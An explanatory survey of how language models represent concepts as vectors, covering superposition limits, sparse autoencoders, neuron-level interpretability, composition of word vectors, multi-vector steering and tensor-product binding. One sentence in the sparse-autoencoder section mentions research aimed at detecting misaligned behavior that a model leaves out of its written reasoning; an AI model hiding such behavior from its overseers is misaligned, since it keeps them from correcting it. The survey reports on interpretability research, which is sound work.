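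Storing a million features, with 10 active and an allowed error of 0.5, requires about 22,000 dimensions. Storing a trillion features instead only doubles the requirement, to about 44,000, because it grows with the logarithm of the number of features. But with a million features, having 20 active instead of 10 quadruples the requirement, to about 88,000. The main limit on storage is therefore the number of features active together.

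*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* also proves that no choice of directions and linear probes can improve on this by much, because the number of dimensions must grow at least in proportion to (k²/log k) log(m/k). Adding a threshold to the probes doesn't help much. Much more complicated methods of reading could work with a number of dimensions proportional to k log(m/k), but a model's next layer can use a feature in a single step only if it can read that feature linearly.

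The formula limits the error even in the worst case, when all the interference adds up. For 300 active features, that guarantee would require about 20 million dimensions, far more than any model has. But random interference mostly cancels out, so for 300 features of strength 1 in 4,096 dimensions, the typical error is about √(300/4,096), or 0.27. The theory shows that a model could store an enormous number of features as directions, but not whether real models do.

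### How a sparse autoencoder works

To look for such features in a real model, researchers train a sparse autoencoder, which is a second, much simpler network. It does for hidden states roughly what sparse coding did for word vectors. The version in Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, has two steps. The encoder calculates the strength of each feature from the hidden state x,

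fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · x + cᵢ),

where the vector eᵢ and the number cᵢ are learned, and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, like the threshold in the plane. The decoder then adds up the feature directions to get a reconstruction,

x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_m d_m.

Training adjusts all the vectors to minimize, on average over many hidden states,

|x − x̂|² + λ (f₁ + f₂ + … + f_m).

The squared distance favors accurate reconstructions, and the penalty favors using few features at low strengths. The number λ sets the balance between them, so a larger λ gives shorter sums with larger errors. The strengths must be measured with each direction scaled to length 1, because otherwise the autoencoder could avoid the penalty by making the strengths tiny and the directions very long. Researchers don't specify the concepts in advance but label the features after training.

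Templeton and colleagues trained three of these dictionaries, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, on hidden states from the middle of Claude 3 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in 2024. The largest dictionary contained a feature, later famous, whose strongest activations were nearly all on references to the Golden Gate Bridge. Its weaker activations included some on other San Francisco landmarks and similar bridges. The feature also responded to mentions of the bridge in Japanese, Russian and Greek, and to photographs of it, although the autoencoder had been trained only on text. When the researchers fixed the feature at ten times its highest normal strength, Claude began to describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge.

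This feature meets two of the tests for a concept, since researchers can read it from the model's state and changing it changes the model's behavior. But a few impressive entries don't show that the dictionary is complete, or that it is the only possible one.

### What the sum leaves out

In the dictionaries of Templeton and colleagues, fewer than 300 features were active per token on average, and together they explained at least 65 percent of the variance in the hidden states. The sum therefore left out up to 35 percent of the variance. The dictionaries also lacked some concepts. Claude could list all the London boroughs, but the researchers found features for only about 60 percent of them, even in the largest dictionary.

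Larger dictionaries contained rarer concepts. From this trend, Templeton and colleagues estimated that a dictionary would need about a billion working features to include one for a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens. (In the largest dictionary, about 65 percent of the features never activated in a sample of 10 million tokens.) But a concept without its own feature may still be represented by a combination of features. For example, features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would be enough to specify New York City.

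*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) uses a different method, the J-lens, to find the concepts that Claude is ready to put into words at a given moment. A comment by Viswanath quotes Anthropic as stating that these concepts account for less than a tenth of the model's internal activity. The rest could still be a sum of directions, but most of those directions would then represent things the model is not about to mention. "Sum of concepts" may be a misleading description of a state that consists mainly of this automatic processing.

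### One dictionary or another

The entries also depend on the size of the dictionary. Templeton and colleagues found one feature for San Francisco in their smallest dictionary, two in the next and eleven in the largest. This is called feature splitting. Bricken and colleagues had seen it in a tiny one-layer model, where a single feature for base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits, split into three. One mainly responded to letters and another to digits. The third puzzled them until they noticed that it responded to base64 strings that encode ordinary text. The split revealed a distinction that the model made and that nobody had thought to look for, so it was not just an accident of the method.

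Bricken and colleagues suggest that there may be an ideal set of fine-grained features, which small dictionaries summarize. But in the larger dictionaries, some features split and then merged with parts of others, rather than each simply dividing into parts, so there is no obvious dictionary size at which to stop.

The penalty can also distort the entries. Suppose a model represents "city" and "San Francisco" by two directions at a right angle, and every mention of San Francisco activates both with strength 1. Two separate entries add 1 + 1 = 2 to the penalty. A single entry pointing halfway between them reproduces the same sum with a strength of √2, or about 1.41. The autoencoder therefore gets a lower penalty if its San Francisco entry includes the city direction and its city entry stays inactive for San Francisco. Researchers call this feature absorption. The resulting feature appears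 to represent "city" but has unexplained exceptions that are absent from the model's own representation.

Dictionaries from different training runs match only in part. Bricken and colleagues trained two copies of their one-layer model from different random starting points and made a dictionary for each. They then paired each feature in one dictionary with the feature in the other whose activations correlated best with it across many texts. The median correlation was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for the models' individual neurons paired in the same way. Many features therefore recur, which is some evidence that they are not just artifacts of the autoencoder. The imperfect matches could come from the dictionaries or from real differences between the two models.

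Bricken and colleagues left open whether models are really made of features or whether features are "just a convenient post-hoc description". Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim mainly to understand models fully by decomposing them into interpretable components. Over the past year, the team has moved toward research that can help with safety soon, such as detecting misaligned behavior that a model does not mention in its written reasoning.

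### Back to single neurons

Others think that researchers have been looking for the components in the wrong place. A neuron is one unit in the feedforward network of a layer. It calculates a single number, its activation, and as Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, explain, it adds that number times one fixed vector to the hidden state. Everything that the feedforward networks contribute is therefore exactly a sum of fixed vectors times strengths, with no remainder and no second network to train. (The token's static vector and the attention heads contribute the rest of the state.)

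Researchers had stopped looking for concepts in individual neurons because many neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. One neuron in the model Bricken and colleagues studied responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. In InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network, a neuron responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Superposition was the leading explanation, and researchers built sparse autoencoders mainly to untangle it.

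In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this explanation was wrong. Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped find some of the original evidence for superposition. When InceptionV1's design was improved without changing its size or training data, 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret. According to *Media Monitor*'s (2026) summary of an MIT Technology Review article, Cammarata now thinks the cat and car neuron detects a V shape that cats and cars share.

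Cammarata estimates that about 90 percent of "neuron poles" (a neuron's positive or negative activations, taken separately) in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job. Another 7 percent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent are not yet understood. Many apparent mixtures turned out to be extensions of one idea. For example, a neuron that first detected the letter sequence "iy" came to detect "diy" during training, and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain that sequence. Cammarata warns that the 90 percent figure depends on how many weak activations are included and on what counts as one job.

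Bricken and colleagues had given a reason to expect real mixtures even without superposition. Suppose a neuron can only be on or off, and there are four equally common, unrelated situations, each followed by its own word. If the neuron turns on for just one of them, the model can predict the next word with certainty a quarter of the time, and otherwise three words are equally likely. The average prediction error, in the units used for training, is then ¾ × ln 3, or 0.82. If the neuron turns on for two of the situations, there are always two equally likely words, and the error is only ln 2, or 0.69. Training would therefore favor a neuron that responds to two unrelated situations. Real neurons have many possible strengths and work in large groups, so experiments are needed to find out how often this happens.

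In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token passes through only a few of many small feedforward networks, called experts. Switching off the weakest 92.2 percent of the activations in the chosen experts raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9 percent. Most neurons had one role, or one that mattered far more than the rest, though some had a mix of roles. Given a short written description of a neuron, another model could distinguish text that activated it from random text with 95 percent accuracy.

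### What a neuron adds

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons add to the hidden state as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active for questions on two seemingly unrelated topics, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, and in both cases it raises the score of "John". In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1 percent of the time or less.

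A fact usually depended on many neurons, but most of them represented something related to it. Steering models with neurons that Shone and Dunlap selected for a topic worked about as well as trained methods, but these neurons were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labeled examples.

Each token still requires many neurons. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested 23 open models to measure how many neurons a model must keep for each token if its error may rise by no more than the same 2.9 percent. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest. But the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000, because the largest model has 36 times as many neurons. In the model that Tigges and colleagues used, the share was about 18 percent, not 7.8 percent, when the count included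 an additional expert that processes every token, which they had left untouched.

These totals cover all layers, so they can't be compared directly with the 300 features that Templeton and colleagues counted at a single layer. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared neurons with sparse autoencoder features in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* and found that neurons describe a model's computations just as sparsely, which weakens one of the main arguments for training a separate dictionary.

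*Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford called Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center thinks researchers understand less than 0.01 percent of what happens inside the best models. Cammarata and these skeptics disagree less than it seems, because researchers could know what most neurons respond to without knowing how hundreds of thousands of them together produce an answer.

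### The model's concepts or a description of them

A sparse autoencoder's dictionary has far more entries than the hidden states have dimensions, so it is not strictly a basis. Many different sums of its entries can fit the same state, and only the sparsity penalty determines which one is chosen.

The term "neuron basis" is correct for the activations in one feedforward layer, which have one number per neuron, but not for the hidden state. In Llama 3.1 8B, about 459,000 neurons add their vectors to a hidden state with 4,096 dimensions, so the vectors would have to overlap even if every neuron had a single clear function. Neurons do have an advantage over dictionary entries, because the model's own calculation determines which ones are active and how strongly. Researchers don't have to choose the size of the list or the penalty, and everyone who studies the same model gets the same list.

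Neither list determines how the later layers use the sum. If the terms are concepts, a larger strength should mean more of the same concept, and adding two terms should give both concepts. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) built counterexamples to both. One steering vector made a model perform a different task at each of four lengths. Two other vectors each steered the model toward their own task, but their sum steered it toward an unrelated third task.

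Hewitt found these vectors by training them to behave this way, so they don't show that the Golden Gate Bridge feature would do the same. Hewitt replies that nobody has defined what makes one steering vector more natural than another. The examples still show that the later layers can respond very non-linearly to a direction, so a label that fits a feature at its usual strength may not fit at ten times that strength.

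The best-tested entries, like the one for the Golden Gate Bridge, are good candidates for concepts that the model uses, because they recur across languages and change its behavior as expected. The case is weaker for the dictionary as a whole, because the number of entries the researchers allowed determines whether San Francisco counts as one concept or eleven, even though the model's hidden states stay the same.

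## Does adding two vectors give the combined concept?

Adding the vectors for an adjective and a noun works fairly well when the adjective contributes about the same meaning to every noun, as "red" does in "red car" and "red ball". It works badly when the adjective's effect depends on the noun, or when the phrase has a meaning of its own, like "hot dog". Inside language models, steering with two vectors at once usually weakens both effects and often makes the text incoherent.

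### Sums, products and matrices

Mitchell and Lapata (2008), in *Vector-based Models of Semantic Composition*, compared ways of combining the vectors of two words, u and v, into a vector p for the phrase. The two main candidates were addition and multiplication,

p = αu + βv and pᵢ = uᵢ × vᵢ,

where α and β are weights and the product multiplies the vectors one coordinate at a time. On a sentence similarity task, the multiplicative models matched human judgments better.

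Whether it is better to add or multiply the coordinates of two vectors depends on what the coordinates mean. Suppose each one is the number of times a context word occurs nearby, divided by the number expected by chance. If "cold" has 6 for "winter" and 0.5 for "spoon", and "soup" has 1 and 8, then multiplying gives 6 and 4 for "cold soup". This is sensible, because "cold" occurs near "spoon" half as often as expected by chance, so it should weaken the link between "soup" and "spoon". Adding gives 7 and 8.5, which strengthens that link.

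The logarithms of these ratios are PMI values, so multiplying the ratios is equivalent to adding their PMI values. Since word2vec's dot products approximate PMI, adding word2vec vectors is roughly equivalent to multiplying the ratios. The 2008 result therefore doesn't count against adding modern word vectors.

Baroni and Zamparelli (2010), in *Nouns are vectors, adjectives are matrices*, gave up the idea that both words need a vector. They represented each adjective as a matrix B that turns a noun's vector v into the phrase's vector,

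p = Bv.

They estimated each matrix from phrases that occur in text, and this model significantly outperformed competing models. However, in 300 dimensions, a matrix represents an adjective with 90,000 numbers instead of 300, and estimating them requires enough example phrases.

An invented example shows what the extra numbers can do. Describe each animal by its typical height in centimeters and by how much that height varies: elephant = (300, 50) and mouse = (3, 1). If the matrix for "small" has the rows (1, −1) and (0, 1), it subtracts the variation from the height. A small elephant is then 250 centimeters tall and a small mouse 2. Adding the fixed vector (−50, 0) gives the same small elephant but a mouse of −47 centimeters. (Addition would do much better if the coordinate were the logarithm of height, because it would then shrink every animal by the same percentage.)

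### Red cars, small elephants, fake guns and hot dogs

Linguists classify adjectives by how an adjective-noun phrase relates to the noun. *Interacting Conceptual Spaces I* (2017) sets out three classes from a 1995 paper by Hans Kamp and Barbara Partee. "Red" is intersective, because red cars are the things that are both red and cars. "Small" is subsective, because a small elephant is an elephant but is not small in general. "Fake" is privative, because a fake gun is not a gun.

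Addition suits intersective adjectives best. It implies that the difference between "car" and "red car" is the same as the difference between "ball" and "red ball". This is plausible, but less so for "red hair" and "red wine".

Adding the vectors for "small" and "elephant" may well put "small elephant" in the right place on a size axis, below "elephant" and far above "mouse". But its position on that axis doesn't show that the elephant is small, because that depends on a comparison with other elephants.

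"Fake" cancels different properties of different nouns. A fake gun doesn't fire and a fake flower doesn't grow. Let the coordinates be appearance, firing and growing, so that gun = (1, 1, 0) and flower = (1, 0, 1). Adding (0, −1, 0) turns a gun into a fake gun, but it turns a flower into (1, −1, 1), which still grows. A matrix that keeps the first coordinate and sets the others to zero works for both. This advantage of matrices over addition is largely untested, because most earlier vector research on adjectives and nouns, including Baroni and Zamparelli's, did not discuss privative adjectives such as "fake", as *Is analogy enough to draw novel adjective-noun inferences?* (2025) points out.

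People learn "hot dog" and "cold war" as whole phrases. Adding the vectors for "hot" and "dog" should give a vector near those for warm animals. The sum for "cold war" may come a little closer to the phrase's meaning, because the static vector for "cold" also reflects its use for unfriendly people. A sum also ignores word order, so "boathouse" and "houseboat" get the same vector.

Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Evaluating Adjective-Noun Compositionality in LLMs*, tested whether language models draw the right conclusions from adjective-noun phrases. In one test, models had to judge, in effect, whether a red car is a red vehicle (yes) and whether a small elephant is a small animal (no). Twelve models from the Llama 2, CodeLlama, Qwen2.5-Coder and Gemma 2 families scored between 33 and 43 on a scale where 100 is perfect. Five of them scored exactly 33.33, the score a model gets by always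 giving the same answer when half the correct answers are yes. In another test, models had to recognize that a trenchcoat is a coat but a turncoat is not, and accuracy ranged from 45 to 96 percent. These models are now two or more generations old, so the scores are weak evidence about current ones.

Linear probes trained on the same models' hidden states did better than chance on the question about elephants and vehicles. Dhar and colleagues conclude that the models represent the combined meaning even when they fail to use it. But a probe could also succeed by detecting that "small" and "red" are different kinds of adjective, without any information about how the adjective combines with the noun.

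### Sums in current embedding models

Nagar, Rawal and colleagues (2025) tested the old formulas for combining vectors on embedding models, which turn a text into a single vector, in *How do Transformer Embeddings Represent Compositions?* They tried to predict the vectors of 8,956 English compounds, such as "bookstore" and "hotdog", from the vectors of each compound's two parts. Besides sums and products, they fitted a regression, p = Au + Bv, where p is the compound's predicted vector, u and v are the vectors of its parts, and the matrices A and B are the same for all compounds.

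A high cosine similarity means little if all of a model's vectors are similar. They therefore also compared the predictions' similarities with those of random pairs of compounds, using a measure of separation that is 0 when the two sets have the same distribution and 1 when they don't overlap.

| Model | Cosine, sum | Cosine, regression | Cosine, product | Separation, sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 0.85 | 0.92 | −0.04 | 0.82 |
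| Mistral | 0.85 | 0.91 | −0.04 | 0.83 |
| OpenAI Large | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.00 | 0.82 |
| BERT | 0.89 | 0.93 | −0.61 | 0.29 |

The simple sum did nearly as well as the regression in the three newer models. Multiplication failed completely, as expected, because the coordinates of these vectors no longer stand for context words, and multiplying two negative coordinates gives a positive one. BERT has the highest cosine similarity for sums but the worst separation, because even its unrelated compounds have similar vectors.

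Comparison with random pairs is a weak test, since "bookstore" should resemble "book" more than "seashell" resembles "turtleneck". Nagar and colleagues ran a stricter test on 300 phrases such as "red ball". In the Google and Mistral models, the vector for "red ball" was closer to the sum of "red" and "ball" than to either word alone. It was also closer to the sum than to the sentence "ball is red-colored", but closer still to "red-colored ball".

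The sum scores higher than the single words partly because of geometry. If the vectors for "red" and "ball" have equal length, a cosine similarity of 0.3 with each other, and 0.6 with "red ball", then their sum must have a similarity of 0.74 with "red ball". The comparison with the sentence is more impressive. The averages over thousands of compounds don't show how far the sum is from the vector for "hotdog".

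The sums worked equally well for invented compounds such as "zoodough", with a cosine similarity of 0.86 in the Mistral model. Nagar and colleagues infer that the ability comes from the models' architecture rather than their training. But the result shows only that trained models can handle new compounds, and there is evidence against the inference.

That evidence comes from a study of sentences by Guo, Xue and colleagues (2025), *Quantifying Compositionality of Classic and State-of-the-Art Embeddings*. They used 2,458 requests to a digital assistant, each labeled with three or four concepts, such as "location", "theater name" and "genre". They averaged the sentence vectors for each of the 90 combinations of concepts. They then left out one combination at a time, found the concept vectors whose sums best fitted the other averages, and added the vectors for the missing combination's concepts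 to predict its average. As a baseline, they shuffled the labels.

In BERT models before any training, the predictions had a cosine similarity of 0.9884 with the real averages, almost the same as the 0.9882 for shuffled labels. After 20,000 training steps, the similarity was 0.88 for the predictions and 0.77 for shuffled labels. The additive structure therefore appeared during training.

Three trained models did clearly better than a baseline with shuffled labels. For SBERT, a small model designed for sentence vectors, the cosine similarity was 0.78, compared with 0.49 for the baseline. The correct combination was among the five nearest to the prediction 59 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for the baseline. OpenAI's embedding model had almost identical results, and Llama 2 had the correct combination among the nearest five 52 percent of the time.

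Guo and colleagues report that additivity declines in SBERT's last layer, where the cosine similarity drops from 0.94 to 0.78. But the shuffled baseline drops more, from 0.83 to 0.49, so the advantage over the baseline is largest in that layer. Some of the additivity also comes from the method, because the SBERT and Llama vectors are averages over the sentence's tokens.

In these averages, the model has already processed the words together. *Understanding Subword Compositionality of Large Language Models* (2025) found that this matters in some models when a word is split into pieces. In Gemma 2 and Aya, adding the vectors of pieces processed separately gave a vector structurally similar to the one for the whole word. In Llama and Llama 3.1, sums worked only if the model had processed both pieces in the same context. When the words are processed together, a sum could work even for "hot dog",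 because the hidden state at "dog" can already represent the food.

### Ideal words

If the vector for "green" on its own is not the best one to add, it may be possible to calculate a better one. Trager, Perera and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Spaces of Meanings*, did this for CLIP, an OpenAI model that places images and texts in the same space so that matching ones have a high dot product. They start from the vectors for whole phrases, such as every combination of five colors and four objects, and look for the closest approximation of the form

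u(color, object) ≈ u₀ + u(color) + u(object).

The solution can be computed using only averages. u₀ is the average vector of all 20 phrases. The "ideal word" for green is the average vector of the four green phrases minus u₀, and the ideal word for house is the average vector of the five house phrases minus u₀.

The phrase "green house" shows how this differs from adding ordinary words, because it suggests a glass building full of plants. Suppose one coordinate represents such buildings, and is 4 for "green house" and 0 for the other 19 phrases. In that coordinate, u₀ is 0.2, the ideal word for green is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, and the ideal word for house is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. The three add up to 1.6, less than half of the 4 for the phrase itself. When Trager and colleagues put the sum of the ideal words into an image generator, it produced green-colored houses.

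They also proved that the sum is exact only if color and object are conditionally independent given any image, meaning that once the image is given, knowing the color doesn't help predict the object any further. This is because CLIP, like a language model, computes probabilities by raising e to the power of a dot product, so adding vectors multiplies probabilities.

This condition is strict, but a weaker one is enough for choosing the right label. If the most likely color for an image doesn't depend on which object one assumes, and the most likely object doesn't depend on which color one assumes, the approximate sums give the same label as the original phrase vectors.

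Trager and colleagues tested this on two sets of images labeled with an attribute and an object. The table shows how often CLIP got both right:

| Vectors used | MIT-States | UT Zappos (shoes) |
|---|---|---|
| Whole phrases | 7.7% | 12.4% |
| Sums of ordinary words | 10.0% | 8.4% |
| Sums of ideal words | 11.5% | 10.8% |

Ideal words scored higher than ordinary words on both datasets, and on MIT-States they replaced 28,175 phrase vectors with 360 vectors. All the scores are low, though, so this tests how well ideal words approximate the phrase vectors in a model that does the task poorly.

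Averaging can also remove an unwanted concept. CLIP's accuracy at telling blond from dark hair in photographs differed between men and women. Trager and colleagues averaged the vectors for each hair color over both genders. This reduced the gap between average accuracy and accuracy for the worst group from 14.9 to 1.6 points, but also lowered average accuracy by 2 points.

### When the parts are too close together

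A sum may contain both concepts and still be hard to distinguish from one concept at higher strength. Suppose two concepts have directions of length 1 with a cosine similarity of 0.9. If both are present at strength 1, projecting the state onto each direction gives 1.9 for both. If only one is present, at strength 1.9, the projections are 1.9 and 1.71. A small error could make these two states indistinguishable. If the directions were at a right angle, the projections would be 1 and 1 for the first state and 1.9 and 0 for the second.

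Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Concept Search*, used this idea to predict which combinations a model will get wrong. They expect such errors because superposition leaves some directions close together. Their measure of interference for n concept vectors is

the largest value, over all i, of (1/n) × the sum of |cos(aᵢ, aⱼ)| over all j other than i.

For two vectors, it is half the absolute cosine similarity.

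They applied it to two-step questions such as the birth year of the author of *1984*. They took one vector from a question about the author of *1984* and another from a question about George Orwell's birth year, and subtracted the average vector for similar prompts from each. They used only questions for which the model could answer both parts separately. In Llama-3.2-3B, accuracy on the combined questions fell as interference rose, with a correlation of −0.855 across groups of questions. A 7-billion-parameter OLMo and a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 gave similar results. Interference between an English fact and a language also helped predict whether a model could recall the fact in that language, except for Chinese in Qwen.

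Grouping the questions makes the relationship look stronger than it is for individual cases. Lu and colleagues also trained small models on SCAN, an artificial language of commands built from words such as "jump", "left" and "twice". In the models trained on the fewest distinct commands, the correlation between interference and a correct answer on individual commands was only between −0.07 and −0.28. Lu and colleagues ruled out command length and several statistics of the training data as explanations. But they didn't move any vectors apart to see whether accuracy improved, so the angle may result from the difficulty rather than cause it. The study also didn't test whether models combine concepts by adding vectors, only whether they succeed at combining them.

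### Steering with several vectors

Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026), in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, did add the vectors. They made steering vectors for 36 features of writing style, such as similes, a formal tone or rhyme. Each was the average hidden state over responses with the feature minus the average over responses without it. They then steered Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B with up to four at once. For pairs, another language model scored the results from 0 to 100 for how well the text showed the two features and for coherence:

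| Method | Qwen, style | Qwen, coherence | Llama, style | Llama, coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum after removing overlap | 46.8 | 36.8 | 56.5 | 56.0 |
| Each vector at its own layer | 49.9 | 40.5 | 53.0 | 47.7 |
| Average of tuned vectors | 45.4 | 47.9 | 52.3 | 65.0 |
| Average at equal length, layer 16 | 36.5 | 97.0 | 46.2 | 94.5 |
| Average at equal length, layer 20 | 56.4 | 75.9 | 49.2 | 87.6 |

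The style scores fell by 16 to 40 points compared with steering for one feature at a time. Subbiah and colleagues count a coherence score below 75 as a failure, so only the averages at equal length passed. With four features, on tasks such as writing emails and summaries, most methods no longer produced the requested styles at all.

Some of this decline occurs because the study averaged the vectors and kept the overall multiplier fixed. An average of two vectors contains half of each, and an average of four contains a quarter of each. Coherence rose as more vectors went into the average, which fits this explanation. A larger multiplier might restore the styles, as Subbiah and colleagues suggest, but it would have to be retuned for each number of features. The two methods that kept each vector at full strength produced some of the least coherent text.

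Removing the overlap between the vectors didn't help much, which suggests that overlap wasn't the main problem. This is a weak test, though, because the method removed overlap only when both vectors worked best at the same layer.

### AND, OR and NOT

Addition is also ambiguous. The sum of the vectors for "political" and "positive" is the same whether the goal is text that is both or text that is at least one of them. Subtraction doesn't work as "not" either, since subtracting a vector for positive sentiment tends to make text negative rather than neutral.

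Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Conceptors for Semantic Steering*, replaced each vector with a matrix called a conceptor, an idea that Herbert Jaeger had developed for an older kind of neural network. If R records how the hidden states for a concept vary together, the conceptor is

C = R (R + α⁻²I)⁻¹,

where I is the matrix that leaves every vector unchanged and α is a setting. Multiplying a hidden state by C keeps the directions in which the concept's hidden states are large and shrinks the others. A direction with strength σ in R is multiplied by σ/(σ + α⁻²), which lies between 0 and 1. The logical operations are

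For matrices A and B, NOT A = I − A, A AND B = (A⁻¹ + B⁻¹ − I)⁻¹, and A OR B = NOT (NOT A AND NOT B), where I is the identity matrix.

Suppose concepts A and B both use one direction, and only A uses another. The operations then multiply the two directions by these factors:

| | Shared direction | Direction only A uses |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| B | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| A AND B | 0.82 | 0.10 |
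| A OR B | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| A AND NOT B | 0.10 | 0.82 |

The AND operation therefore requires the two concepts to share directions. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues measured this overlap on a scale from 0 to 1. They chose one pair of concepts with little overlap, politics and sentiment (0.19), and one with more, abortion and LGBTQ rights (0.50). Gemma-2-2B answered 300 multiple-choice questions for each pair. Each question had one option related to both concepts, one related to each concept alone, and one related to neither.

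Combining politics and sentiment with AND raised the average probability of the option related to both from 0.26 to 0.32, though the model didn't choose that option more often. For abortion AND LGBTQ rights, the average probability of the option related to both rose from 0.29 to 0.34. The clearest effect came from abortion AND NOT LGBTQ rights, which raised the probability of the option about abortion alone from 0.20 to 0.27 and lowered that of the option about LGBTQ rights alone from 0.31 to 0.22.

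These changes are modest and come from the best settings for each method. The experiment shows that the operations have roughly the intended effects, but it did not include a sum of two steering vectors, so it does not show that AND works better than addition.

For single concepts, Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues did compare conceptors with adding vectors. On 500 new prompts, conceptors moved Gemma-2-2B's text toward the sentiment target 68 percent of the time, against 56 percent for adding vectors. For politics and depression, the advantage was only 3 to 4 percentage points. They report that conceptors produced broken text in 13 percent of settings when they changed the hidden state only partly, compared with 58 percent for one way of adding vectors and 30 percent for another. Replacing the state completely was more effective but broke the text in 38 percent of settings.

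### When addition works

Suppose that adding one fixed vector to a language model's final hidden state for any noun gave the state for "red" plus that noun. Then, for any two possible next words, putting "red" before the noun would have to multiply the odds of one over the other by the same factor for every noun. "Hot" clearly violates this requirement, because putting it before "dog" greatly raises the odds of "mustard" over "leash", while putting it before "bath" does not. Trager and colleagues' independence condition is the equivalent requirement for images.

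Real adjectives probably never meet the condition exactly, but they come closer within a limited set of nouns. "Red" is more consistent across cars, balls and doors than across cars, hair and wine. Vectors calculated from whole phrases, such as ideal words, also fit better than vectors of isolated words, as long as the set contains few exceptions like "green house".

Inside a model, the later layers must also be able to use the sum. Evidence from steering suggests adding only a few vectors and keeping the total change small enough that the text stays coherent. Lu and colleagues' results suggest that having directions far apart also helps, whereas AND works best on concepts that overlap.

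No weighted sum of the vectors for "hot" and "dog" gives the concept of a hot dog, the food. Mikolov and colleagues avoided this problem in word2vec by treating common phrases as single words, each with its own vector. A language model can instead form the combined concept in its layers when it processes "dog" after "hot".

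## How can a vector record who did what to whom?

"Dog bites man" and "man bites dog" contain the same words, so adding up the word vectors gives the same result for both. For example, if dog = (1, 0) and man = (0, 1), and we leave out the shared verb, both sums are (1, 1). Recording which item fills which role is called binding. Adding word vectors alone can't do this, but it works if we first multiply each word's vector by a representation of its role. The vectors that language models form for short, simple sentences fit this scheme fairly well, but there is less evidence for complicated sentences.

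### Multiplying each word by its role

Roles can have vectors too, for example agent = (1, 0) for the one who bites and patient = (0, 1) for the one who gets bitten. Adding these to the word vectors still doesn't show who bit whom. Dog + agent + man + patient and man + agent + dog + patient both equal (2, 2), because a sum doesn't preserve which role goes with which word.

The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky proposed multiplying them instead. In this scheme, the tensor product representation, every item in a structure is a filler, and its position is a role. The tensor product of a filler and a role, written f ⊗ r, is a matrix with one row for each number in the filler and one column for each number in the role. Each cell holds the product of the two numbers. Adding the matrices for all the pairs gives the matrix for the sentence:

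| | Top row | Bottom row |
|---|---|---|
| dog ⊗ agent | (1, 0) | (0, 0) |
| man ⊗ patient | (0, 0) | (0, 1) |
| **Dog bites man** (sum) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| man ⊗ agent | (0, 0) | (1, 0) |
| dog ⊗ patient | (0, 1) | (0, 0) |
| **Man bites dog** (sum) | (0, 1) | (1, 0) |

The two sentences now have different matrices. Unbinding recovers who did the biting by multiplying the matrix by the agent vector, which means taking the dot product of each row with (1, 0). The result for "dog bites man" is (1, 0), the vector for "dog", and the result for "man bites dog" is (0, 1), the vector for "man".

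Unbinding also works when the role vectors are linearly independent but not at right angles. As with probes and steering vectors, the best vector for reading a role is then different from the one used to write it. If patient were (0.6, 0.8), for example, multiplying "dog bites man" by the agent vector would return dog + 0.6 × man. Multiplying by (1, −0.75) would return exactly "dog", because that vector has a dot product of 1 with agent and 0 with patient.

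The drawback, which *Learning to See Analogies* (2020) points out, is that the matrices are much larger than the vectors that went into them. A filler and a role with 64 numbers each produce a matrix with 4,096. Researchers who look for this scheme in real networks therefore allow a linear map W to compress the matrix into a vector h of the network's own size:

h = W(f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …) + b.

For a fixed role, this formula is linear in the filler, so each role acts as a matrix that multiplies the word's vector, much like Baroni and Zamparelli's adjective matrices. The sentence's vector is then the agent matrix times the vector for "dog", plus the patient matrix times the vector for "man", plus b.

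That is still a linear combination. The dispute is over whether the vectors being added stand for "dog" and "man" or for "dog as agent" and "man as patient". A defender of the linear representation hypothesis could treat "dog as agent" as one more concept with its own direction. But if all such directions were unrelated, a model with 50,000 words and 20 roles would have to learn a million of them. With tensor products it needs 50,000 word vectors and 20 matrices, and what it learns about a word in one role carries over to the others.

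### Fitting the scheme to trained networks

Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, tested whether ordinary networks learn this scheme without being designed to use it. They trained an encoder that consists only of the formula above. It receives a list of filler–role pairs, and its output should match, as closely as possible, the vector that an already trained network computes for the same input. Training adjusts the filler vectors, the role vectors, W and b to improve this match.

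Zhang and McCoy began with small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and compress it into a single vector. The networks had learned to copy or reverse sequences of six numbers, so they had to record each number's position. Zhang and McCoy replaced each network's vector with the encoder's approximation and ran the rest of the network from it. On average, the networks still produced the correct sequence 99.97 percent of the time.

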